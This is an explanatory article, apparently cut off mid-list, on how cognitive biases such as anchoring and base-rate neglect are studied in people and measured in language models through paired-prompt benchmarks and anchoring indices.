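# Detecting Cognitive Bias in Language Model Reasoning

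## Fast judgement errors in people and in language models

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement that comes from being influenced by something irrelevant or ignoring something relevant. Psychologists have studied such biases in people since the 1970s. Since at least 2022, researchers have also looked for them in large language models and found similar errors. For example, both people and models may shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number, or ignore how rare a disease is when making a diagnosis. The research on models takes its vocabulary and many of its test designs from the research on people.

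### Heuristics and the experiments of the 1970s

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a small number of mental shortcuts, or heuristics. They compared these to judging distance by how sharp an object looks. Distant objects look less sharp than near ones, so blur is a fair guide to distance, but in poor visibility it makes people overestimate how far away things are. Heuristics are likewise useful most of the time, but when they fail, they err in a predictable direction.

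To demonstrate anchoring, the pull of an estimate towards a value seen earlier, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by adjusting up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65, even though the number had nothing to do with the United Nations. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

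An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, but not far enough.

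Another experiment tested whether people use base rates, meaning how common a condition or event is before anyone considers evidence about the particular case. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group of participants believed the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other believed the reverse. By the rules of probability, the first group's odds for "engineer" should have been more than five times as high as the second's, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. They judged by how closely a sketch resembled their picture of an engineer, a shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman named representativeness. With no sketch, people used the base rate correctly and answered 70% or 30%, but when they read a sketch written to be uninformative,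 both groups answered 50%.

The third shortcut, availability, means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard a list of well-known men and women and wrongly said that whichever sex had the more famous names also had more names on the list. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people with a statistical education avoid the elementary mistakes these shortcuts cause but make similar ones when a problem is less transparent.

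### Fast and slow thinking

Many psychologists explain these errors by dividing thought into fast, effortless intuition and slow, effortful deliberation. Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the labels "System 1" and "System 2", and Güss and Powell (2026) still count the theory among the most influential in cognitive psychology. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is five. On the traditional account, intuition supplies the ten cents, and only people who stop to deliberate reach five. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defended a version of this view in which fast processes produce a default answer that stands unless slower reasoning intervenes.

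Researchers disagree about how literally to take the division between fast and slow thinking. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) argued against the assumption that intuition can't produce the correct answer to such puzzles. He cited a large 2020 study in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll restricted people's ability to deliberate across a wide range of classic bias tasks. Accuracy fell from 62% to 52%, but it should have fallen much further if correct answers depended on slow thinking. Other experimenters asked people to answer each problem twice, first under time pressure or while holding something else in memory, and then with unlimited time. People whose final answer was right had often been right the first time. De Neys conceded that no such experiment can rule out a moment of deliberation, because the theory has no cutoff for how many seconds of thought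 count as slow.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, went further and recommended dropping the two types of thinking. They argued that nobody has shown that the features usually grouped together (unconscious, efficient, unintentional, hard to control) occur together. Defenders of the theory replied that it needs only one defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that such a feature can't be used to predict anything if it doesn't correlate with any others.

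"Fast" and "slow" are therefore safest as descriptions of how much time and effort went into an answer. The labels should be applied to language models with caution, because the resemblance between a quick reply and System 1, or between a long written chain of reasoning and System 2, may be superficial. In the seven models that *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) covers, including Qwen3-thinking, more deliberation had no effect on anchoring.

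### A base-rate problem worked in full

Suppose a condition affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10% of the people who do not. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the condition?

The tempting answer is about 90%. But 90% is the chance of a positive result for a person who has the condition, and the question asks for the chance of the condition in a person who has a positive result. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, connects the two:

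- The chance of having the condition and testing positive is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009.
- The chance of being healthy and testing positive is 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099.
- The chance of testing positive at all is the sum, 0.108.
- The chance of having the condition after a positive result is 0.009 ÷ 0.108 = 0.083, or 8.3%.

The same sum is easier to follow in natural frequencies, meaning counts of people in an imagined population. Take 1,000 people:

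| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 people with a positive result, 9 have the condition, or one in twelve. A positive result raises the probability of illness from 1% to more than 8%, but most positives still come from healthy people because they far outnumber the sick. If 10% of people had the condition, the same test would yield 90 true positives and 90 false ones, and a positive result would mean a 50% chance of illness.

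Doctors find this hard. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, described giving 160 gynaecologists an almost identical problem about breast cancer screening, with a false-positive rate of 9% instead of 10%. The correct answer was about 9%, but 60% of them put it between 80% and 90%, which is base-rate neglect. Another 19% answered 1%, which was the probability before testing. After one training session on natural frequencies, 87% could do the calculation. The format helps even without training. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, gave physicians four diagnostic problems. The physicians were right in 10% of cases with probabilities and in 46%, still less than half, with natural frequencies.

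The error can also occur when the disease is not rare. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* (Westover, Westover and Bianchi, 2011) gives the example of a hypothetical group of children with abdominal pain, 11% of whom had appendicitis. Fever occurred in 56% of the children with appendicitis and 13% of the others, so a child with fever had a 36% chance of appendicitis. According to the paper, most physicians put that chance close to 56%.

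### Five biases and what they look like in medicine

Diagnosis is well suited to studying these errors because a case usually has a right answer and a record of the steps towards it. Researchers have studied them in doctors and, more recently, in models that answer medical questions. Five biases matter most in diagnosis.

| Bias | Definition | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A value or idea met earlier, the anchor, pulls an estimate or diagnosis towards it. | A referral letter suggests migraine, and the doctor still leans towards migraine after new findings point elsewhere. |
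| Base-rate neglect | The base rate gets too little weight in a judgement of probability. | A doctor treats one positive screening test for a rare disease as near-proof of illness. |
| Availability | Examples that come easily to mind make something seem more likely than it is. | After several cases of pneumonia in a week, a doctor suspects it in the next patient who coughs. |
| Confirmation bias | Evidence for a favoured idea counts, and evidence against it does not. | A doctor who suspects heart failure notes the breathlessness and passes over a normal blood marker. |
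| Premature closure | A person commits to a conclusion before there is enough information to support it. | A doctor settles on acid reflux in a 55-year-old with sudden chest pain and never checks the heart. |

Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, list anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure among the most frequent biases in medicine, and add that biases often combine. A doctor who misses a heart attack could show all three by anchoring on the word "reflux" in a triage note, discounting the signs that do not fit, and ending the investigation early. Each bias can lead to the same wrong diagnosis, so identifying the bias requires examining the steps that led there.

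Speed alone is not a sign of error. Experienced doctors recognise patterns quickly, and these shortcuts usually work, as Corrao and Argano point out. A fast diagnosis is biased only if the doctor was influenced by irrelevant information or overlooked something relevant.

### Why a language model might make similar errors

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts a vast body of mostly human writing well. In fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of good answers, and often on people's ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and a reasoning model is one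 trained to write a long trace before answering. Everything in the trace becomes part of the passage the model continues, so an early guess could influence later steps much as the first few multiplications influenced the students' estimates.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces cognitive biases in models to three sources. The first is the training text, which contains human errors of judgement, and a model that predicts this text well reproduces some of them. The second is the design of the network. Most current models interpret each word using only the words before it, so the order of information matters regardless of the training text. The third is fine-tuning, because the people who rate answers have biases, and training towards their ratings can amplify them.

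Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own usual instruction data and each other's, training each of the four combinations three times. They scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did, and the pattern recurred in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned. But the grouping was loose. On a standard measure of clustering with a maximum of 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

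Fine-tuning also affected the models' biases. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After their usual fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Swapping the instruction data mostly left the direction of the effect unchanged. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning then brings out. That fits their results, but the evidence comes from a few small models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

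A model's answers also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In one version, people always chose the larger sum, such as 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would do the same, so these choices don't show which currency people like. Both models still favoured the currency that people had picked. In a further experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The more loss aversion a summary reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even though the text presented it as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of the copying may have come from following that instruction.

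None of these explanations matches the usual account of human bias, which cites limited mental capacity, social pressure and emotion. Similar behaviour does not prove a similar cause. *LLMorphism* (2026), an essay about people who come to see their own minds as language models, warns that similar language is not sufficient evidence of similar cognitive architecture, and this applies equally to reasoning from people to models. The cause may also differ between models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces how an irrelevant number influences a model's internal computation, and describes pathways that vary with model family and instruction tuning.

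A remedy that works for people therefore won't necessarily work for language models. Gigerenzer remarked in 2011 that probabilities and natural frequencies are all the same to a computer program. That is true of a program that applies Bayes' rule, but only an experiment can show whether it is true of a program that learned from human writing.

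## Measuring bias by changing one detail of a prompt

Most experiments on cognitive bias in language models follow the plan of the wheel-of-fortune study. Researchers write two versions of a question that differ in one detail, which should not affect the answer. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference. The design suits models well because a model normally starts each conversation with no record of the last, so the same model can answer both versions. Psychologists need two groups of people, because answering one version affects how a person answers the other.

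### How a paired test works

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested anchoring with pairs of prompts like this one:

1. The control version casts the model as a marketing manager who must set a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The model chooses one of 11 options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.
2. The treated version adds one question, which asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. A program generated the 87, and the rest of the text stays the same.
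3. The model answers each version in a separate conversation, ideally many times.
4. The researchers compare the average answers.

Repeating a prompt matters because models usually pick their words partly at random. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) found that a single model's answers to the same task varied considerably. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Obada Kraishan set it to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and collected ten answers to each version. Malberg and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always takes the most probable next word. They asked each question once but wrote 1,000 tests for every bias.

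Kraishan's score for the shift is:

s = k × (mean treated answer − mean control answer) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of answer options, so n − 1 is the largest possible shift and the score runs from −1 to 1. The value of k is 1 if the bias would raise a person's answer and −1 if the bias would lower it.

Suppose a model's answers average option 5.0 in the control and 6.6 in the treatment, on a scale of 11 options. The anchor is high, so k is 1, and the score is (6.6 − 5.0) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Since the options are ten percentage points apart, the anchor raised the average budget by 16 percentage points. If the anchor had been low, k would be −1 and the same rise would score −0.16, because a low anchor would have moved people's answers down.

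Other scores suit particular biases better. For example, the anchoring index compares the gap between estimates with the gap between anchors, and the base-rate slope measures how far an answer moves as the base rate changes.

### Why direction and size both matter

A model that scores 0.3 in one scenario and −0.3 in another has an average score of zero, so it looks unbiased even though an irrelevant detail swayed it both times. The average of the absolute values is 0.3, which shows the detail's effect.

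Size alone is no better, because random variation in the answers also increases it. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose its answers at random. Its average signed score was 0, as expected, but its average size was 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 real models, which averaged 0.36. Repeated sampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If single answers typically differ from their mean by one option on an 11-option scale, comparing two sets of ten answers will produce an average size of about 0.04 by chance.

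It is also easy to get the direction of a bias wrong. Kraishan tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on items for six biases from the Malberg benchmark. Only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in humans. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project because of what it has already cost) went in the opposite direction in all seven models. This is surprising because Malberg and colleagues had measured clear human-like framing and loss aversion with the same benchmark.

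The reversal may be real, since the models are newer, or it may come from how the scores were calculated. In its most common form, the Malberg formula subtracts the treated answer from the control answer, then multiplies by k. Kraishan reversed the subtraction but took k from the benchmark. Unless Kraishan adjusted k to match, a shift in the human direction would come out negative. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* defines positive scores as human-like, which would require that adjustment, but does not describe it. The sizes of the shifts are the same either way.

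### Two large studies

Malberg and colleagues started from a chart of 188 cognitive biases and kept 30 that management researchers often discuss. They wrote a control template and a treated template for each bias, then used GPT-4o to fill in the details for 200 business scenarios. The benchmark has five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, or 30,000 in total. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found flaws in three. In 2024 they ran all 30,000 on 20 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

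All 30 biases appeared in at least some models, and most average scores were in the human direction. The highest average was 0.54, for information bias, the wish for more information even when it can't change the decision. Framing averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39. Only status-quo bias and the disposition effect had strongly negative averages. The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. In both cases, the models favoured change, which people tend to resist.

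These figures are on a different scale from s because Malberg and colleagues divided each shift by the larger of the two answers instead of by the length of the scale. The shift from 5.0 to 6.6 that scored 0.16 above would score 0.24 under their formula. A move from option 1 to option 2 scores 0.50, while a move from option 6 to option 7 scores only 0.14. Their list of biases also leaves out base-rate neglect and premature closure, two of the errors that matter most in diagnosis.

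In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested fewer biases on more models. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenario templates for eight biases and made 25 variations of each. They wrote every variation at five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with background information and instructions on how to answer well. The 45 models ranged from Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave nearly 2.9 million answers in total.

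A program classed each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated to the question. Averaged across the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and was generally lower for larger models. Models did fairly well at avoiding confirmation bias and availability bias. They did worst on representativeness, for example when a prompt encouraged guessing someone's job from their clothes.

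More detail in the prompt usually reduced bias. The share of biased answers on availability questions fell from 27.8% at the lowest level of detail to 12.9% at the fourth. But it rose from 33.3% at the first level to 47.7% at the third on questions about overattribution, the habit of explaining behaviour by character and overlooking circumstances. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra detail drew attention to the misleading parts of the prompt.

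The percentages are harder to interpret than a paired score because the study had no control version. In one example, the model is told that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates and is asked how many people live in the state. Knipper and colleagues would class an answer in the hundreds of thousands as anchoring. But a small model might guess that low without the anchor, and only a control prompt could show this. The scoring can also make a weak model look less biased, because unrelated answers are included in the total but not counted as biased. The Malberg benchmark has a similar weakness. Llama 3.2 1B had a surprisingly low average bias on it, but failed to choose any option in 33% of its tests.

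### Biases that people do not share

Both studies began with biases known from people. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, added a group that has no direct human counterpart. Their taxonomy sorts 11 kinds of bias into four families:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Judgement and decision | Anchoring, base-rate neglect, sticking with a bad investment |
| Information processing | Framing, availability, believing a claim because it is familiar |
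| Social and belief-related | Confirmation bias, overconfidence |
| Response | Agreeing with the user, writing at length, choosing the first option |

Response biases come from the way developers train models. Huang and colleagues gave opinion questions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with the 36.8% expected by chance. In a paired test, if the treated version also lists the options in a different order, this preference could be mistaken for framing or anchoring. Malberg and colleagues guarded against this by reversing the order in half of their tests.

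Warnings also affected the families differently. Prompts that warned against a bias made the models' choices much less dependent on the order of the options. On judgement questions, the warnings lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Accuracy there meant giving the same answer as in the control version, so a change in either direction counted as an error.

The taxonomy covers more biases than Huang and colleagues tested. They used one existing dataset per family and acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover confirmation bias or availability. They tested the social family with stereotypes about groups of people, and the judgement family with the Malberg benchmark, which has no test named for base-rate neglect.

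They also looked for the biases inside Llama and Qwen. A simple classifier used a model's internal activity to identify whether a prompt encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Subtracting the corresponding pattern of activity while the model ran reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. But subtracting random patterns also reduced biased answers, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better, so the experiment is weak evidence that the researchers had located the biases.

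### What can go wrong

A model's training data may include the test. The bat-and-ball puzzle and the engineer-lawyer problem appear in many books and web pages, usually with the answer and an explanation of the trap, so a correct reply may only repeat what was in the training data. New scenarios help until they are added to training data too. The Malberg benchmark has been public since 2024, with a request not to train models on it that can't be enforced. Some of the models Kraishan tested with it in 2026 could already have been trained on it.

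Small changes in presentation also affect the result. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran Malberg tests for nine biases on eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered the questions both in isolation and after an earlier message from the user. Even when that message was neutral, the average size of the bias score rose by between 0.019 and 0.086 in seven models and fell by 0.101 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest rise, for Llama-3.1-8B, was about a quarter of the model's original score. Anchoring barely changed, while the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) grew markedly. The study compared the sizes of the scores but not their directions, so part of the increase could be instability rather than a stronger human-like bias. Either way, a score from an isolated prompt may not hold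 in a conversation.

The answer format can also cause problems. Kraishan had to discard 7.2% of Qwen3-Instruct's answers, mostly on anchoring questions, because the model gave a raw figure, such as a percentage, when the prompt asked for an option number. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring side factors, such as answer format, that can make a competent model fail.

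A study can collect many answers and still test only a few scenarios. Kraishan collected 12,350 answers but used only five scenarios for each bias. Repeating those five gives a more precise average for them but doesn't show whether the bias would appear in a sixth. Even if all five shifted in the same direction, that would happen by chance one time in 16. Kraishan allowed for this by treating each scenario, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis. Of the four apparent reversals, only the one for framing was then statistically reliable.

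The hardest problem is deciding whether a detail is irrelevant. The marketing prompt doesn't mention that 87% came from a random generator, so a manager who heard that question from a colleague might reasonably take the number as a hint about normal budgets. Similarly, one of Knipper and colleagues' examples describes an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and boots and the other wearing dress pants and a shirt. They count it as bias to pick the second person as the therapist, because they consider both equally likely. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence.

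### Are the models really making mistakes?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, develops this point into a general objection in *Cognitive bias in large language models*, which he first circulated in 2023 and has since revised. He counts something as a bias only if it breaks a genuine standard of good reasoning. To judge a model, he asks whether the same behaviour would be irrational in a person. He applies this test to three published claims of bias and finds them all weaker than they appear.

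One concerns a logic puzzle in which four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Strict logic requires turning over the ace and the seven, because only an ace without a two can break the rule. Fewer than one person in ten does so, and many turn over the ace and the two. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that choosing the ace and the two is sensible for someone who wants to learn whether aces and twos tend to go together, if both are rare. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, also tended to choose the two, and Thorstad argues that the same defence applies to the model.

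In another study, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt placed a tempting but wrong partial solution in front of programming problems. Two code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen, became less accurate and often copied the wrong lines. Thorstad replies that the misleading text usually contained the opening lines of a correct solution, and that the models had learned from mostly helpful material. To show bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have had to prove that the models relied on the text more than was justified.

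Thorstad also disputes a study by Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng, who trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories. One category, "no interaction", made up 85.2% of the dataset. They then replaced every medical term in the test descriptions with "N/A". They argued that an unbiased model would now choose each category 20% of the time, so they measured availability bias as the distance from 20%. Thorstad replies that the model had learned a base rate from its training. With little else to go on, it should have strongly favored "no interaction", and if anything it favored that category too little.

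Adding 20 points to each of Lin and Ng's scores recovers how often the model chose "no interaction":

| Training examples | Bias score | Share of "no interaction" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3% |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7% |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0% |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0% |

Thorstad is right that 20% is a poor standard. It depends on how many labels the dataset has, and merging the four types of interaction into one would raise it to 50%. His claim that the model chose "no interaction" too rarely fits the fully trained version, which chose it 72.0% of the time, but not the version trained on 100 examples, which exceeded the base rate by more than 12 points. He also describes the tendency as growing steadily with more training, which it did not.

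The right standard also depends on the task. If the model's answers should mirror the base rate, the target is 85.2%. If the model should be right as often as possible, it should always choose the most common category, which none of the five versions did. By either standard, the fully trained model gave the base rate too little weight, which is base-rate neglect. Thorstad's argument therefore counts against availability bias but not against base-rate neglect. Even the base-rate neglect is uncertain, because the words left around each "N/A" may still have hinted at the right category.

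Thorstad accepts that some alleged biases are real. In a summary of the earlier version of his paper, he agreed that another study had found real framing effects in a language model, and called them undesirable. His defence is weakest when a question has an answer that anyone can calculate. Knipper and colleagues give the example of choosing between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second is a mistake, because the first succeeds 89% of the time.

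To test for anchoring, researchers can state in the prompt that the number is random. Tversky and Kahneman did the equivalent when they spun a wheel in front of their participants to pick the number. If the model's estimate still moves towards the number, the model can't be treating it as a reasonable hint.

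## Anchoring on irrelevant or misleading numbers

Language models differ widely in how much an irrelevant number affects their estimates. In tests from autumn 2026, one model's estimates followed a random number almost one for one, while other models barely reacted to it. Researchers compare models using a score called the anchoring index, which works for questions about anything from the price of a cinema ticket to the water needed to grow the world's avocados.

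### The anchoring index

Researchers ask the same question once with a high anchor and once with a low one. The original anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman published in 1995, is the gap between the two estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. A score of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and a score of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reports that people usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

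Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used a version based on natural logarithms, which compares ratios instead of differences:

index = ln(high-anchor estimate ÷ low-anchor estimate) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

Suppose the true value is 100. The high anchor is 150, which is the true value multiplied by 1.5, and the low anchor is 66.7, which is the true value divided by 1.5. A model estimates 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one.

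- The estimates give ln(110 ÷ 95) = 0.147.
- The anchors give ln(150 ÷ 66.7) = 0.810.
- The index is 0.147 ÷ 0.810 = 0.18.

The original formula also gives 0.18 here, but the two formulas differ when only one anchor has an effect. If the low anchor pulls the estimate all the way down to 66.7 and the high anchor leaves it at 100, the original index is 0.40. If the high anchor pulls the estimate up to 150 and the low anchor leaves it at 100, the original index is 0.60. The logarithmic index is 0.50 in both cases because it counts an error by a factor of 1.5 equally in either direction.

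### When moving towards a number is reasonable

A high index is a sign of bias only if the number carries no information. Suppose a model guesses 100, then reads a figure from a source it trusts as much as its own guess. A fair compromise would be about 122 if the figure is 150 and about 82 if it is 66.7. These estimates give an index of about 0.5 without any error by the model, whereas the same index would be entirely due to anchoring if the figures were random.

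Some experiments blur this distinction. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave models hints that the prompt described as ones that "may or may not be relevant", and asked for an educated guess based on the information provided. A model that uses such a hint is arguably following instructions. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations, told the seller to exploit anchoring, and concluded that anchoring influences models as it does people. But a buyer can also learn something from an opening price about what the seller hopes to get, so some movement towards it may be sensible.

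Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues designed AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark, with this problem in mind. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several kinds of prompt.

### SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind CogBias, built SynAnchors, a dataset of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 drafted questions from a few human-written examples, and people then filtered them and looked up the answers. They tried to choose facts that models were unlikely to have memorised.

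Sixty of the questions use a comparison. In one, the model first answers whether the world's avocado growers use more or less than 10.85 billion cubic metres of water a year, then gives its own estimate in the same conversation. The low-anchor version uses 3.65 billion, and the true figure is 6.9 billion. The other 40 questions open with an unrelated statement. One prompt mentions 514 notifications on a phone before the question of how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (the answer is 15).

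The researchers normally collected 100 answers to each version. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. They counted an unrelated-number question as anchored if the number made a significant difference and changed answers by more than 20% on average. Seven of the 11 models show the range:

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Anchored, comparison questions | Anchored, unrelated numbers | Anchored, all questions |
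|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The stronger models mostly ignored unrelated numbers, but their answers still shifted on about a third of the comparison questions. They may have treated the number in the comparison as a hint, since nothing in the prompt marked it as arbitrary. Or the comparison anchors may have had more effect because they were believable, at between half and twice the true value, whereas an unrelated number could be absurd as an answer, such as 514 centimetres for how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks. SynAnchors can't separate these explanations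 because the two kinds of question differ in both respects.

The scoring also ignores direction, so a question can count as anchored even if the answers moved away from the anchor. Ordinary variation in a model's answers can be enough to exceed the 20% threshold, and then only the significance test keeps the question from counting as anchored.

Some of the questions, such as how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket, have no right answer. When Jhang reviewed the 60 comparison questions for reuse, 24 failed. Nineteen had no factual answer, three were ambiguous, and two had doubtful answers.

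Simple changes to the prompt did little to reduce anchoring. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to think carefully about the question, the share of anchored questions rose slightly, to 36.8% for Llama and 43.0% for Qwen. Adding a relevant fact to the prompt, such as the number of households in the UK for a question about plastic waste, left Qwen's share at 40.0% and raised Llama's to 50.5%. The extra facts may have acted as new anchors, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

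### The same number from two sources

Jhang's experiment, published in November 2026, addressed the main weakness of SynAnchors by keeping the number the same and changing only its stated source. It used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 new, with anchors set at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source", and a third had no anchor.

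The difference between the two indices shows how much the model's response to a number depends on the number's source. An uncertain model that reasons well should score near 0 for the random number and higher for the number from a reliable source. A model that knows the answer should ignore both, since both numbers are wrong.

Jhang also compared two answer formats. The model gave either a single number or five estimates with weights, which a program then averaged. With the random number and a single answer, the models differed enormously:

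- Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, had an average index of about 0.95. Its high-anchor estimates were typically 2.15 times its low-anchor estimates, and the anchors themselves differed by a factor of 2.25.
- gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, had an average index of about 0.04, which corresponds to a difference of around 3% between its two estimates.
- GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices.

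A model's index depends partly on the answer format. Asking for five estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

A low index can also mean that a model could already answer the question correctly without the anchor. Before the main experiment, Jhang ran a preset check for this, using ten separate questions. GPT-6.1 Sol triggered the check, as did Gemini 3.8 Flash at both its low and high reasoning settings. Jhang still reported their anchoring scores but dropped the planned significance tests, because a model that can already answer a question doesn't need an anchor. GPT-6.1 Sol's low index is therefore weak evidence that it resists anchors when it is uncertain.

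The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b are more informative, since neither triggered the check. Jhang tested whether both models' answers shifted towards the random number and found no statistically reliable effect. This doesn't rule out an effect, and one can't tell from ten pilot questions which of the 50 main questions a model knew. Jhang included Qwen3-8B as a benchmark and planned no significance tests for it, so its figure is descriptive.

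### Confidence matters more than accuracy

Jhang's check assumes that knowing the answer protects a model from anchors. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that a model's confidence in its answer predicts resistance to anchors, whether or not the answer is right. They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families. Two were only pretrained, two were also instruction-tuned, and two were distilled, meaning they were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

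Each of the 50 questions had nine possible answers. For Mahatma Gandhi's age at death, which was 78, the options ran from 64 to 79. The prompt contained either the question alone or the question after a statement that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79. Instead of asking for a written answer, the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option. They took three measurements:

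- **Confidence** was the highest probability the model gave to any option when there was no anchor.
- **Error** was the distance between the model's average answer and the truth, also without an anchor.
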